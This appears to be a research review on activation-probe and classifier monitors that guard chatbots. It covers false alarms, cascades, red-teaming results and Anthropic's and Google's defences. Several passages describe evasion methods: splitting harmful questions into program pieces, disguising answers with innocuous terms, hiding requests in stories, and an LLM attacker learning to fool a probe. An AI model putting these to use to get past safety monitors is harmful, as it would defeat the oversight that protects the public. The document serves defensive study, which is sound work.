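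### Probes that learn the wrong pattern

Some probes fail because their harmful and harmless training examples also differ in ways unrelated to harm. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on one collection of harmful prompts and one of harmless prompts. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the same collections, but caught at most 31% of the harmful requests in HarmBench.

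The researchers tested what the probes had learned by replacing the harmful part of each request and keeping the grammar, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of these prompts as harmless. When the researchers reworded the harmless versions, the figure rose to between 83% and 100%, so the probes had relied heavily on phrasing. The harmful and harmless training prompts each came from a single collection, so the probes could use any difference in style to tell them apart. Google's training data made this harder because it included harmless questions that resemble attacks.

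More varied training data reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, combined 18 datasets of attacks and harmless text, and repeatedly trained a probe on 17 of them and tested it on the other. On Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 0.996 in an ordinary test and 0.912 on unseen datasets. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points. A classifier identified a prompt's source dataset from the activations 89% of the time, so the probe could easily learn to recognise the source instead of the attack. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, and none improved results on unseen datasets by more than 0.7 points.

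Text classifiers didn't consistently do better in this test. At similar false positive rates, Fomin's probe caught 53% of prompt injections hidden in other material and Meta's Llama Guard caught 27%. On plainly harmful requests, which Llama Guard was built to detect, it caught 97% and the probe 65%.

*Prompted to Discriminate* reports that adding a short instruction to classify the user's message, and reading the activations at the end of that instruction, raised AUROC on unseen datasets by up to about 4 points without any new attack data. On two of the three models, asking for the meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as asking for "malicious" and "benign". The instruction also usually helped probes that combine scores from many tokens, as Google's do.

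### Using language models to find a probe's mistakes

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* reports that probes trained on synthetic conversations to recognize situations that could lead to significant harm generalized well to varied real-world data. In *Red-teaming Activation Probes using Prompted LLMs*, Blandfort and Graham (2025) rebuilt one of these probes on Llama-3.3-70B and confirmed an average AUROC of 0.91 on datasets unlike its training data.

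They then asked other language models to write conversations that the probe would misjudge. After each batch, a judge model decided which conversations were really high-stakes, and the attacking model received the results before trying again. It had no access to the probe's inner workings. These are the shares of GPT-5's conversations that succeeded:

| GPT-5's goal | First batch | Second half of the batches |
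|---|---|---|
| A serious situation that the probe misses | 8.0% | 63.6% |
| A minor situation that the probe flags | 20.0% | 88.0% |

The probe tended to miss serious matters described in bland, procedural language. It raised false alarms over clearly fictional exercises, such as a mock government briefing on a financial crisis. The other three attacking models found far fewer mistakes.

These percentages come from a deliberate search, so they don't estimate the probe's error rate on ordinary conversations. Some of the "mistakes" are also debatable. For instance, the judge labelled a problem with updating the postal address on an investment account as high-stakes. Still, GPT-5 learned where the probe was weak using only feedback on its attempts, even though the probe had a good average on existing datasets.

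### Being exposed to an attack and acting on it

A probe can also correctly detect something other than what its operator needs to know. Suppose a user asks an AI agent when their next yoga class is, and somebody has hidden an instruction in the calendar telling the agent to send an email. The agent has been exposed to an attack, but it might ignore the instruction and just answer the question.

*Exposure Is Not Commitment* (Sinha, 2026) tested whether probes detect the attack itself or predict that the agent will act unsafely, using 280 cases with Qwen2.5-7B. The agent took the unsafe action in 141 cases and ignored the attack in 99, and the other 40 contained no attack. Sinha first trained a probe in the usual way, to separate the unsafe cases from all the rest. It distinguished attacked from clean cases perfectly, even when the agent had behaved safely (AUROC 1.000), but its AUROC for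 predicting which attacked cases would turn unsafe was only 0.672. Before the agent acted, the probe flagged all 240 attacked cases, including the 99 in which the agent went on to ignore the attack.

Sinha then retrained on attacked cases only, so that the presence of an attack no longer helped predict the unsafe action. The AUROC for this prediction rose to 0.763 with the same simple probe and 0.853 with a better type. The better type reached 0.896 on Mistral-7B and 0.912 on OLMo-2-7B.

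Activations had no clear advantage for this task. A classifier that used only the words and two-word phrases in the visible text scored 0.855 on Qwen. The better probe generalized poorly, with an AUROC of 0.572 on attacks with different wording, while the simple one scored 0.756. Only 33 of the 160 cases in that test were unsafe, and no attack in the study was designed to account for the probe.

Monitors that read text also need to distinguish attacks the agent obeyed from attacks it refused. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested language models as monitors on injection attacks of both kinds. Monitors that judged the content of the conversation had an AUROC of 0.52, because the malicious text was present either way, while those that judged the agent's actions scored 0.99. The monitors that judged actions had an easier task than Sinha's probes,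 because they could see the action.

An exposure alarm can still be useful, for example by making the agent ask the user before it sends anything. But if the alarm stops the task altogether, the attacker can disrupt an agent that would have ignored the attack.

### Which failures can design or data fix?

The long-input failure came from the probe's design, since the selected probe fixed it using the same short training data. Design also explains most of the missed jailbreaks. The averaged linear probe missed 70.48% of them, while a linear probe that took the highest value of a running average missed 2.95%. The averaged probe had detected the harmful passages, but averaging its scores over the whole input hid them. The running-average probe raised far too many false alarms to use. The ordinary attention probe and the selected probe avoided this problem and missed slightly fewer jailbreaks.

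The multi-turn failures are most likely due to a lack of training data, because 41 examples can't cover many of the ways a conversation can turn harmful. Kramár and colleagues didn't test whether adding more examples would help. The probe's design may also matter. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) reports almost perfect detection of attacks that split a harmful task into innocent-looking steps. Its detector scores how far the activations have moved since the conversation began, so it is less suited to requests that are harmful from the first message.

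Sinha's first probe used suitable activations, but its training data made the wrong comparison. Changing the comparison fixed much of the problem. More data can also make probes less likely to rely on shortcuts. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) found that larger training sets narrowed the performance gap between familiar and unfamiliar settings for probes that detect exposure to injections.

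Probes still miss many rewritten requests. The selected probe missed 42.46% of them, only 5 percentage points fewer than the averaged linear probe, and training on long inputs lowered the attention probe's miss rate only to 35.50%. Probes also still perform worse on unseen datasets in general, since neither Fomin's remedies nor the added classification instruction eliminated this drop.

Whether adding data counts as patching depends on what the new examples represent. Long documents and long conversations are normal ways to use a chatbot, so a developer can include them in training before anyone uses them in an attack. But if Google trained its probe on Gemini 2.5 Pro's stories to catch similar ones, that would be attack-specific patching, and an attacker could switch to another disguise.

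New training data also tends to help most on inputs that resemble it. Training the attention probe on long inputs reduced missed attacks by 87 percentage points on long inputs, but by less than 8 points on multi-turn attacks and rewritten requests. Similarly, circuit breakers trained on one category of harm protected best against similar categories. Even a large collection of past attacks doesn't guarantee that a probe will recognize a new one. Fomin's probe missed 57% of HarmBench's requests after training on 16 other datasets.

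The ten-token windows are a more general fix because they should help with any short harmful passage in a long input, whatever the attack. But Kramár and colleagues had to discover that long inputs were a problem before they could design a probe to handle them.

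## How many false alarms can a monitor for rare attacks afford?

When attacks are rare, even a very accurate monitor can raise mostly false alarms. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) introduces the problem with a medical test that gives the right answer for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. Suppose 1 person in 10,000 has the disease. Among a million people, the test flags 99 of the 100 who are sick, but also 9,999 who are healthy. Someone who tests positive therefore has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Most people guess far higher because they overlook the base rate, which is the share of people who have the disease.

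### Axelsson's calculation

Axelsson imagined a small computer network that produces a million log records a day. It suffers two intrusions a day, and each leaves traces in about ten records, so 20 records come from intrusions. Bayes' rule gives the probability that an alarm is real:

> P(*I* | *A*) = P(*I*) P(*A* | *I*) / [P(*I*) P(*A* | *I*) + P(not *I*) P(*A* | not *I*)]

Here *I* means that a record comes from an intrusion and *A* means that it sets off an alarm. P(*I*) is the base rate, 0.00002. P(*A* | *I*) is the share of intrusion records that the detector catches, and P(*A* | not *I*) is its false positive rate. For a detector that catches everything and flags 1 harmless record in 100,000, the result is:

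> 0.00002 × 1 / (0.00002 × 1 + 0.99998 × 0.00001) ≈ 0.67

This detector is wrong in a third of its alarms. The same formula gives these results for other detectors:

| Intrusion records caught | False positive rate | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 20 | 10 | 67% |
| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 14 | 10 | 58% |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 20 | 1,000 | 2% |

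Missing 30% of the intrusion records makes the alarms only slightly less reliable, but a higher false positive rate makes them almost useless. For at least half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate can't be much higher than the base rate multiplied by the detection rate. Axelsson doubted that even rule-based detectors could reach a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 while still catching half of all intrusions. Axelsson acknowledged that the number of intrusions was a guess, but a somewhat different guess would lead to the same conclusion.

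### The same calculation for a chatbot

Suppose that a chatbot handles ten million exchanges a day and 100 of them are harmful. Its monitor catches 90% of the harmful ones and flags 0.05% of the harmless ones:

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 5,000 | 9,994,900 | 9,999,900 |

About one alarm in 57 (1.8%) is real. Catching the other ten harmful exchanges would raise this to only 2%. For half of the alarms to be real, the monitor would have to flag no more than about 1 harmless exchange in 111,000, which is 55 times fewer than it flags now.

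The traffic figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. With 10,000 harmful exchanges a day instead of 100, the same monitor would raise 9,000 true alarms and about 5,000 false ones. The base rate also differs between users, and is very high for someone who tries hundreds of versions of a jailbreak, so several alarms on the same account are much stronger evidence than a single alarm.

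An exchange that the monitor lets through has a one in a million chance of being harmful. That chance is low partly because harmful exchanges are already rare, making up only 1 in 100,000 of all exchanges before any monitoring.

### What an alarm costs

Whether 5,000 false alarms a day are too many depends on how the developer responds to them.

If each alarm leads to a refusal, 5,000 people a day don't get an answer to a harmless question. Most of them can reword it or look elsewhere, so the average harm is small. But the refusals fall mainly on people whose work is close to a dangerous subject. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for Gemini flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts and 6.71% of short, harmless questions about cybersecurity. Circuit breakers have a similar problem with borderline requests.

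A second check by another model uses some computation and perhaps adds a short delay. If the exchange passes, the user may never know about the alarm. Far more false alarms are therefore acceptable from a monitor that only triggers such checks than from one that refuses requests.

Human review takes much more time. In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (Layman and Roden, 2023), participants who saw mostly false alarms spent an average of 21.4 seconds on each one. At that speed, reviewing 5,090 alarms a day would take about 30 hours. Those participants had only a short table of facts to read, though. If a reviewer needs five minutes to read a conversation, the same alarms would take 424 hours, or 53 people working eight-hour shifts, to find 90 harmful exchanges.

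A ban can take away a tool someone relies on for work. If the developer banned a user after one alarm, about 98% of the bans would be mistakes. Waiting for several alarms helps. A user with 100 harmless exchanges would have a 4.9% chance of setting off at least one false alarm and a 0.002% chance of setting off three, if false alarms were independent of each other. But some users set off repeated false alarms because of the subjects they ask about. A toxicologist whose first question sets off the monitor will probably set it off again with the next one, so even repeated alarms need a closer look before a ban.

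### What repeated false alarms do to people

Axelsson thought that if few alarms were real, security staff would learn to ignore them all, even when they had time to investigate. Burglars have long exploited this habit by breaking in during the day, when guards are used to false alarms.

Alahmadi and colleagues describe a possible case in their study of security analysts. In 2013 attackers stole customers' card details from the American retailer Target, which had recently installed a $1.6 million malware detector. The detector raised an alarm and a team in Bangalore passed it on, but the security centre in Minneapolis took no action. The detector could also have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's staff had switched that feature off. The researchers say security centres commonly do this because false alarms make them reluctant to let a tool act by itself.

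In one study, 12 of 20 security staff surveyed found the number of alerts overwhelming. An analyst interviewed for the study had a customer who sold a product called a "drop table". That is also a database command that attackers use to delete data, so every sale set off an alarm. The analysts couldn't switch off the rule because they needed it to catch real attacks.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, counted the alerts at an American supercomputing centre with a security team of nine. Its network monitor raised 115 million alerts in about four years, or between 24,000 and 134,000 a day. Only 0.01% were connected to successful attacks. About 49% correctly detected activity that turned out to be legitimate, and at least 27% came from attacks that failed. The centre blocks some suspicious addresses automatically, so people don't have to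 read every alert. The monitor still could not have revealed 4 of the 11 successful attacks in the period. The centre's network is unusually open to outside researchers, so other organizations may have fewer alerts.

These studies show that analysts get far too many false alarms, but not how much worse they work as a result. Layman and Roden tested this with 51 people, mostly recruited through a university's computing courses and mailing lists. Each judged 50 alarms about accounts that had logged in from two distant cities within a short time. For one group, half of the alarms were false, and for the other, 86% were. The median results were:

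| | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Real alarms passed on for investigation | 83% | 86% |
| Share of passed-on alarms that were real | 80% | 33% |
| Time for the whole task | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

The difference in the first row was not statistically significant. Most of the drop in the second row follows from the base rate rather than worse judgement. The first group passed on roughly a fifth of its false alarms. If the second group had judged each alarm just as well, about 39% of the alarms it passed on would have been real, because it saw many more false ones. Both groups also made the right decision about three-quarters of the time. The clearest harm was to speed. The task took less than an hour, so it can't show how people respond to months of false alarms.

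People may become less accurate as real attacks become rarer. In *Hacking the Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) gave people an email task and found that malicious messages were more likely to succeed when they made up only 1% of the total. The chatbot example is close to this level, since 1.8% of the alarms sent for human review are real. Sawyer and Hancock call the problem a "prevalence paradox", because better automatic defences make the remaining attacks rarer and so easier for people to miss.

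Reviewers also need enough information to check an alarm. Layman and Roden cite earlier experiments in which people who couldn't verify alarms tended to either obey them all or ignore them all. A probe that outputs only a score could leave its reviewers similarly unable to verify alarms.

### When a high AUROC hides a useless alarm

Researchers usually compare monitors by AUROC, but an operator has to choose one threshold. In a 2026 study of alarm policies, Gao tested whether monitors with good AUROCs also make good alarms. An AI agent read material containing a hidden instruction, and the monitors predicted whether the agent would carry it out. The agent attempted each case ten times, and Gao counted a case as a false alarm if the monitor flagged any attempt in which the agent behaved safely. Gao set the thresholds on separate cases, aiming to keep false alarms below 5% or 10%.

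One monitor, which averaged activations over the whole prompt, had an AUROC of 0.922 on individual attempts. Of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the instruction at least once, it caught none at its 5% setting and four at its 10% setting.

Suppose, for example, that a monitor scores 8 out of 100 harmless cases higher than every harmful case and the other 92 lower. A random harmful case then outscores a random harmless one 92% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.92. But the monitor can't catch any harmful case without also flagging those eight harmless ones, so it is useless to an operator who can tolerate only 5% false alarms.

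Other monitors in the same test had the opposite problem. Their thresholds were set for a 10% false alarm rate, but their actual rates were between 18.7% and 20%. The lower rate is 14 of 75 cases. Gao calculates that a result at least this bad would occur less than 0.2% of the time if the test cases resembled those used to set the threshold. The test cases involved different user tasks, so they probably didn't resemble the earlier ones. An operator who sets a threshold using last month's traffic could have the same problem if users start doing new kinds of tasks.

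Setting a strict threshold also takes a lot of data. Suppose an operator sets the threshold at the highest score among *n* independent harmless cases. The probability that the true false positive rate is above 5% is then at most 0.95<sup>*n*</sup>, which first falls below 5% when *n* is 59. By the same calculation, confirming a rate of 0.05% would take about 6,000 cases, and confirming Axelsson's 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000. In another of Gao's tests, a monitor of a web-browsing agent had an AUROC of 0.874, but Gao's procedure set no threshold because it had only 23 independent harmless tasks to set one with.

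The operator also has to decide whether one case is a single step or a whole task. An agent may take many steps to finish a task, and a false alarm at any step can interrupt it, so the risk grows with the number of steps, as it does with the number of tokens in a long input. If each step has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 40.1% over ten steps and 64.2% over twenty. To keep the rate for a ten-step task at 5%, the monitor could falsely flag only about 0.5% of steps. Real steps are rarely independent, so a 5% rate per step could produce a rate anywhere from 5% to 50% for a ten-step task.

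Gao planned for at least 40 unsafe cases but got 38, so describes the evidence as insufficient to validate an alarm. The test also used only one small agent and one kind of attack. The result still gives developers a good reason to measure performance at the threshold they intend to use. In a separate experiment on predicting refusals, Gao trained a monitor specifically for low false positive rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% setting the share of cases it caught rose from 77.8% to 81.1%, and it raised fewer false alarms. A version designed for the 5% setting did worse than the original.

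### Cascades

The main answer to the base-rate problem is a cascade, in which a cheap detector screens everything and passes suspicious cases to a more accurate one. Suppose that the first stage flags 5% of harmless exchanges and 95% of harmful ones. Of the exchanges that reach the second stage, it flags 1% of the harmless ones and 95% of the harmful ones:

| | Harmless | Harmful | Share that is harmful |
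|---|---|---|---|
| All exchanges | 9,999,900 | 100 | 0.001% |
| Flagged by the first stage | 499,995 | 95 | 0.019% |
| Flagged by both stages | 5,000 | 90 | 1.8% |

Neither stage would be good enough alone, but together they match the monitor in the earlier example, which caught 90% of harmful exchanges and flagged 0.05% of harmless ones. The first stage can raise half a million false alarms a day because each one only triggers a second check. But the second stage never examines the five harmful exchanges the first stage missed, so it can't catch them.

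The second stage's false positive rate has to be 1% on the exchanges that reach it, which already look suspicious. A detector that flags 1% of ordinary traffic might flag 5% of these exchanges, and the cascade would then raise 25,000 false alarms instead of 5,000. It therefore helps if the two stages make different mistakes, and Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a text classifier tend to do so.

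Cascades also save compute. Anthropic's first cascade used two text classifiers. The smaller one used about a third as much compute as the larger one and screened all traffic, passing about 10% on to the larger one. The cascade therefore used about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the compute needed to run the larger classifier on all traffic. The production system replaced the smaller classifier with a probe that uses almost no compute and escalated 5.5% of traffic, for a total of about 0.055. This is about an eighth of the first cascade's total, which agrees with the reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report.

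In Google's cascade, the probe decides alone when its score is very low or very high, and Gemini 2.5 Flash judges the uncertain cases in between. With about 8% of cases going to Gemini, the combination made fewer errors than either detector alone, although the margins of error are wide. It could also beat Gemini's error rate at about a fiftieth of the cost. Past some point, sending more cases to Gemini made the results worse, because the probe was right about some cases that Gemini got wrong.

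### Refusal rates on real traffic

In December 2025, Anthropic trialled its production system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, alongside the live service. The probe escalated 5.5% of traffic and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal, so fewer than 1 in 100 escalated exchanges were flagged.

Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% with 0.38% for the first classifiers. That figure comes from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, who describe it as the increase in refusals when they added classifiers to Claude. Most of the improvement seems to have come before the probe. Cunningham and colleagues report these figures for their own systems:

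| System | Traffic refused | Computing cost compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 0.073% | 100% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 0.038% | 150% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Production system with a probe | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The production system refused slightly more traffic than the two systems before it but was far cheaper to run. The measurements come from different periods, so small differences may not mean much.

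None of these percentages is a measured false positive rate, because some of the refused exchanges were presumably harmful. On ten million exchanges, a refusal rate of 0.05% means 5,000 refusals. If 90 of them were correct, the false positive rate would be 0.049%, and 98% of the refusals would be mistakes. If 3,000 were correct, the false positive rate would be 0.02%, and 40% of the refusals would be mistakes. When almost all traffic is harmless, the refusal rate is therefore a rough upper limit on the false positive rate, but it doesn't show what share of refusals were mistakes. To estimate that share, the company would have to review a sample of refused exchanges and decide which ones its rules should have allowed.

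### Choosing between false alarms and misses

Any threshold reflects a judgement about how many false alarms to accept to catch one more attack. Kramár and colleagues made theirs explicit by choosing each probe's threshold to minimize a weighted average of error rates, with a weight of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic and 5 for missed attacks. Their scoring also gives false alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions a weight of 2, because they consider occasional mistakes there acceptable.

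The false positive rate on ordinary traffic therefore counts ten times as heavily as the miss rate. But there are far more harmless exchanges than attacks, so a single miss can still count for much more than a single false alarm. In the chatbot example, missing one more attack raises the miss rate by 1 percentage point. This carries the same weight as a rise of 0.1 points in the false positive rate, so one miss counts as much as 10,000 false alarms. If there were 10,000 attacks a day instead of 100, one miss would count only as much as 100 false alarms.

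Kramár and colleagues originally gave misses a weight of 1, but changed it because the probes missed too many attacks. The change had these effects on their selected probe:

| | Misses weighted 1 | Misses weighted 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 0.21% | 0.7% |
| Short attacks missed | 16.71% | 8.58% |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | 39.38% | 26.25% |
| Rewritten requests missed | 69.61% | 42.46% |

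On ten million ordinary exchanges a day, the change would raise false alarms from 21,000 to 70,000. That would be far too many for a system that refuses every flagged request, but a cascade could send all 70,000 to a second model, which would still check less than 1% of traffic.

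## Once these monitors are deployed, does the patching stop?

The patching hasn't stopped so far. Anthropic and Google both use activation probes to guard commercial models, and researchers at both companies expect attackers to keep finding ways past their defences. Image recognition researchers ran into this problem earlier, when they built many detectors that worked well until somebody deliberately attacked them.

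### Detectors of manipulated images

A change too small for a person to notice can make an image classifier label a photograph of a dog as a truck. Researchers struggled to build classifiers that resist these altered images, called adversarial examples, so some tried to detect and reject them instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten such detectors and defeated them all. Fifteen years earlier, Wagner had helped develop mimicry attacks on detectors that monitor a program's system calls.

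Their attack looks for the altered image *x′* that solves this problem:

> minimize ‖*x′* − *x*‖² + *c* · *ℓ*(*x′*)

The first term keeps *x′* close to the original image *x*. The second is low when the classifier gives the label the attacker wants, and *c* weights it against the first. To fool a detector as well, the attacker redefines *ℓ* so that it is low only if the detector also accepts the image. A program then adjusts the pixels step by step to reduce the total.

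One of the ten detectors took its input from the classifier's inner layers, much as an activation probe does. Its performance depended on the attacker:

| Attacker | Result |
|---|---|
| Uses simple attacks | The detector catches 99% |
| Uses a stronger attack but doesn't know about the detector | It catches 81% and flags 28% of ordinary images |
| Has full access to the detector | The attack defeats it, with changes 34% larger but still invisible |
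| Knows how the detector was trained but has no access to it | 84% of attacks on a substitute detector also fool the real one, or 98% with larger changes |

The last row is the closest to an attack on a commercial chatbot, whose developer keeps the probe secret. But the attacker in that row still had full access to the image classifier, while a chatbot's users don't have the model's weights.

Another detector flagged images whose activations in the last hidden layer were unlike those of ordinary images. On small colour photographs, 80% of adversarial examples scored as more normal than the originals. The most successful detector classified each image many times with random parts of the classifier switched off, and checked whether the answers agreed. Evading it on the colour photographs took changes about five times as large, but people still couldn't see them.

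Chatbots are harder to attack in some ways, because an attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount and the model's answer has to remain useful after the request is disguised. But language models can now search for disguises by trial and error. GPT-5 learned to fool a probe this way in Blandfort and Graham's experiment, using only feedback on its attempts.

### Tramèr's argument

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proved that rejecting a suspicious image and working out what it shows are closely linked tasks, although rejecting it seems much easier. The proof concerns detectors, which are classifiers that can reject an image instead of labelling it. A detector is robust up to a distance *ε* if it labels the original image correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within *ε*.

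Suppose that a detector is robust up to a distance of 8, and an attacker alters a picture of a cat by 4. Anyone with this detector can build a classifier that always answers "cat":

1. Run the detector on the altered picture. If it gives a label, that label is correct, so use it.
2. If it rejects the picture, search all images within 4 of the altered one until the detector accepts one, and use that label.

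The search always succeeds, because the original image is within 4 and the detector accepts it. Any image the search finds is at most 4 + 4 = 8 from the original, and the detector never gives a wrong label within that distance. A detector robust up to *ε* therefore yields a classifier robust up to *ε*/2.

Tramèr used this result to check 14 published detectors. One paper reported 75% accuracy against changes of up to 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75% accuracy against changes of up to 1.45. The best classifier at the time had 30%. The results for 12 of the 14 detectors implied a classifier far better than any that existed, although none of the papers claimed such a breakthrough. Most of the papers had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks, and other researchers later broke several of them.

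The proof doesn't rule out a good detector, because the search in step 2 is far too slow to run in practice. It only shows that such a detector would be as surprising as a slow classifier of matching robustness. The proof also needs a measure of distance in which going from one input to another through a third is never shorter than going directly. Tramèr notes that the usual way of measuring adversarial patches, which change one region of an image, doesn't meet this condition. Jailbreaks are even harder to measure, since a plain request and a story that conceals it may have few words in common.

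The theorem also covers only whether a successful attack exists, not how long it takes to find. A monitor that lengthens the search from an hour to a month would be valuable, even if the attacker eventually succeeds.

For language models, the evidence so far is mostly experimental. Nasr and colleagues (2025) found that attackers who know about a defence can bypass most existing guardrails.

### Anthropic's classifiers, 2025 to 2026

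Anthropic has published unusually detailed results for several generations of one defence. Sharma and colleagues describe the first test, in which the company invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying. None of them got the prototype to answer all ten target questions about weapons with even half the detail an unprotected model would give.

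That prototype refused far more requests than later versions. A more practical version blocked over 95% of an automated set of jailbreaks, compared with 14% for the model alone.

These classifiers learn from written rules about harmful content, but their training included known attacks from the start. Sharma and colleagues gave a language model descriptions of existing jailbreaks, had it write new attacks, and added these to the training data. They also trained the input classifier to block users' attempts to set up a code with the model.

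Further testing found two ways past this design:

- **Reconstruction attacks** split a harmful question into pieces, for instance by hiding each piece in a different function of a computer program, and tell the model to reassemble and answer it.
- **Output obfuscation** makes the model disguise its answer, for example by calling chemicals "food flavorings".

Anthropic responded by replacing its separate classifiers for requests and answers with one for the whole exchange, which made both kinds of disguise easier to recognize. The two cascades followed. Cunningham and colleagues had people attack each system and counted serious weaknesses, meaning attacks that got more than five of eight questions answered in at least half the detail of an unprotected model:

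| | Separate classifiers | One classifier for the exchange | Two text classifiers | Production system with a probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded model | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Attempts | 695,000 | 226,000 | 569,000 | 198,000 |
| Serious weaknesses | 13 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Weaknesses per thousand attempts | 0.0187 | 0.0088 | 0.0088 | 0.0051 |
| 95% interval | 0.010 to 0.032 | 0.001 to 0.032 | 0.003 to 0.021 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

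The rate fell by almost three-quarters, but the last figure is based on a single weakness. The intervals are calculated here from the counts, on the assumption that weaknesses turn up independently at a constant rate. If so, the production system's true rate could be anywhere from about 1/150 of the first system's measured rate to 1.5 times that rate. If it equalled that measured rate, testers would find an average of 3.7 weaknesses in 198,000 attempts, and would have a 12% chance of finding one or none. Real attempts are often long runs of small variations by one person, so the uncertainty is probably larger than the intervals show.

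The test also changed. For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and gave testers the old ones to practise on, along with the scoring guides. It removed the limit on attempts, raised the top reward to $35,000, and paid less for attacks that answered only some of the questions. Practice material should make weaknesses easier to find. Unlimited attempts may encourage people to send many careless ones, which would lower the rate per attempt even if the defence had not improved.

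The guarded models also differed. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this affects the comparison between the first two systems much, because earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers.

A better classifier would not have fixed every weakness. In the first test, an apparent universal jailbreak turned out to exploit a programming error that let the system send up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. Cunningham and colleagues therefore recommend testing the complete system. They also say that regular attacks by human testers remain essential because automated tests cover only a limited range of cases.

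### What a successful attack costs the attacker

Disguising a request can make a model worse at answering it. Cunningham and colleagues applied two attacks to Claude Opus 4 while it took GPQA Diamond, a difficult multiple-choice science test. Both attacks split up the question and disguised the answer. The model scored 74.2% without the attacks, 32.3% with one and 49% with the other.

Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The model normally beats guessing by 49 percentage points, but it kept only 7 of those points under the first attack and 24 under the second. A person without scientific training who used the first attack would get many wrong answers and could not easily spot them.

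This makes the classifiers more useful than a count of successful jailbreaks suggests, because an attacker who gets past them may end up with a much less capable assistant. But Cunningham and colleagues worry about the large difference between the two attacks, and think attackers can probably find disguises that weaken the model less. A more capable model might also lose less of its ability under the same disguise.

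### Google's probes

Kramár and colleagues at Google write that their work informed the successful deployment of probes against cyber misuse in Gemini, but that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks. They cite the evaluation by Nasr and colleagues as evidence that reducing this rate is extremely hard and may be impossible.

Their own attacks were fairly simple. They first tried a method like PAIR, but it was not significantly better than a single prompt asking Gemini 2.5 Pro to hide the request in a story. The selected probe missed 42% of the stories, so an attacker may not need to adapt to the probe.

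The probes can still be worth using because most people who ask for help with a cyberattack are probably not skilled at evading detection. The selected probe caught most plainly worded attacks and nearly all existing jailbreaks, using very little compute. Attackers therefore have to disguise their requests better, which takes time and leaves failed attempts for the developer to examine.

### What developers combine

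No developer described here relies on a probe alone. Anthropic's production system runs a probe on every exchange and a text classifier on the suspicious ones, and the model itself is trained to refuse. The company also pays outside testers through its bounty programme, and FAR.AI and the British and American governments' AI institutes have tested versions of the system.

OpenAI's 2025 system card for GPT-5, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, describes a fast classifier that flags conversations about biology for closer inspection. OpenAI has also trained later models on attacks found by GPT-Red, its automated attacker.

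Kramár and colleagues suggest combining probes with user-level measures such as account-level monitoring, which looks for patterns across all of one person's conversations. An attacker may need hundreds of failed attempts to find a jailbreak that works, and the monitor can catch those attempts even if it misses the one that succeeds.

Anthropic's tests give a rough idea of how visible this searching can be. Cunningham and colleagues counted attempts only from people who had more than 5% of their requests refused, to exclude those using the programme for other purposes. The system refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. Over 1,000 requests, someone counted as a tester would have more than 50 refusals, while an ordinary user would average 0.5. If refusals were independent, an ordinary user would have less than a one in a billion chance of ten or more refusals.

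Some harmless users set off the monitor repeatedly because of their work, so a developer would still need to look at what they were asking. An attacker can also spread attempts over many accounts, practise on an open-weight model, or get a finished jailbreak from someone else. Account-level monitoring works best against people who search for jailbreaks themselves and do it from a single account.

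The developer then quickly retrains against the jailbreaks it notices, as in Rapid Response. This is attack-specific patching, and it is still necessary after adding a probe, because any disguise that gets past both the probe and the text classifier needs a fix.

### When the guarded model changes

A new version of a model can break its probe even without an attacker, because the probe depends on how one particular version represents words. Text classifiers are less affected because they work on the words themselves, which mean the same thing whichever model wrote them.

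In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two small open models, changed the models and ran the old probes again. Quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, reduced a probe's AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1% to 3% of cases. Fine-tuning, which trains the model further, did so in 43% to 54% of cases, and about one probe in seven fell below 0.70, the level Duan considers unusable. Probes for private information degraded most and probes for refusals least.

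The updated models usually still contained the information, since probes retrained on them typically recovered 98% of the loss. Duan also found a repair, called realignment, that needs no labelled examples. The developer runs the same texts through both versions of the model and calculates a matrix that converts the new activations into approximations of the old ones. The old probe then works on the converted activations. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it.

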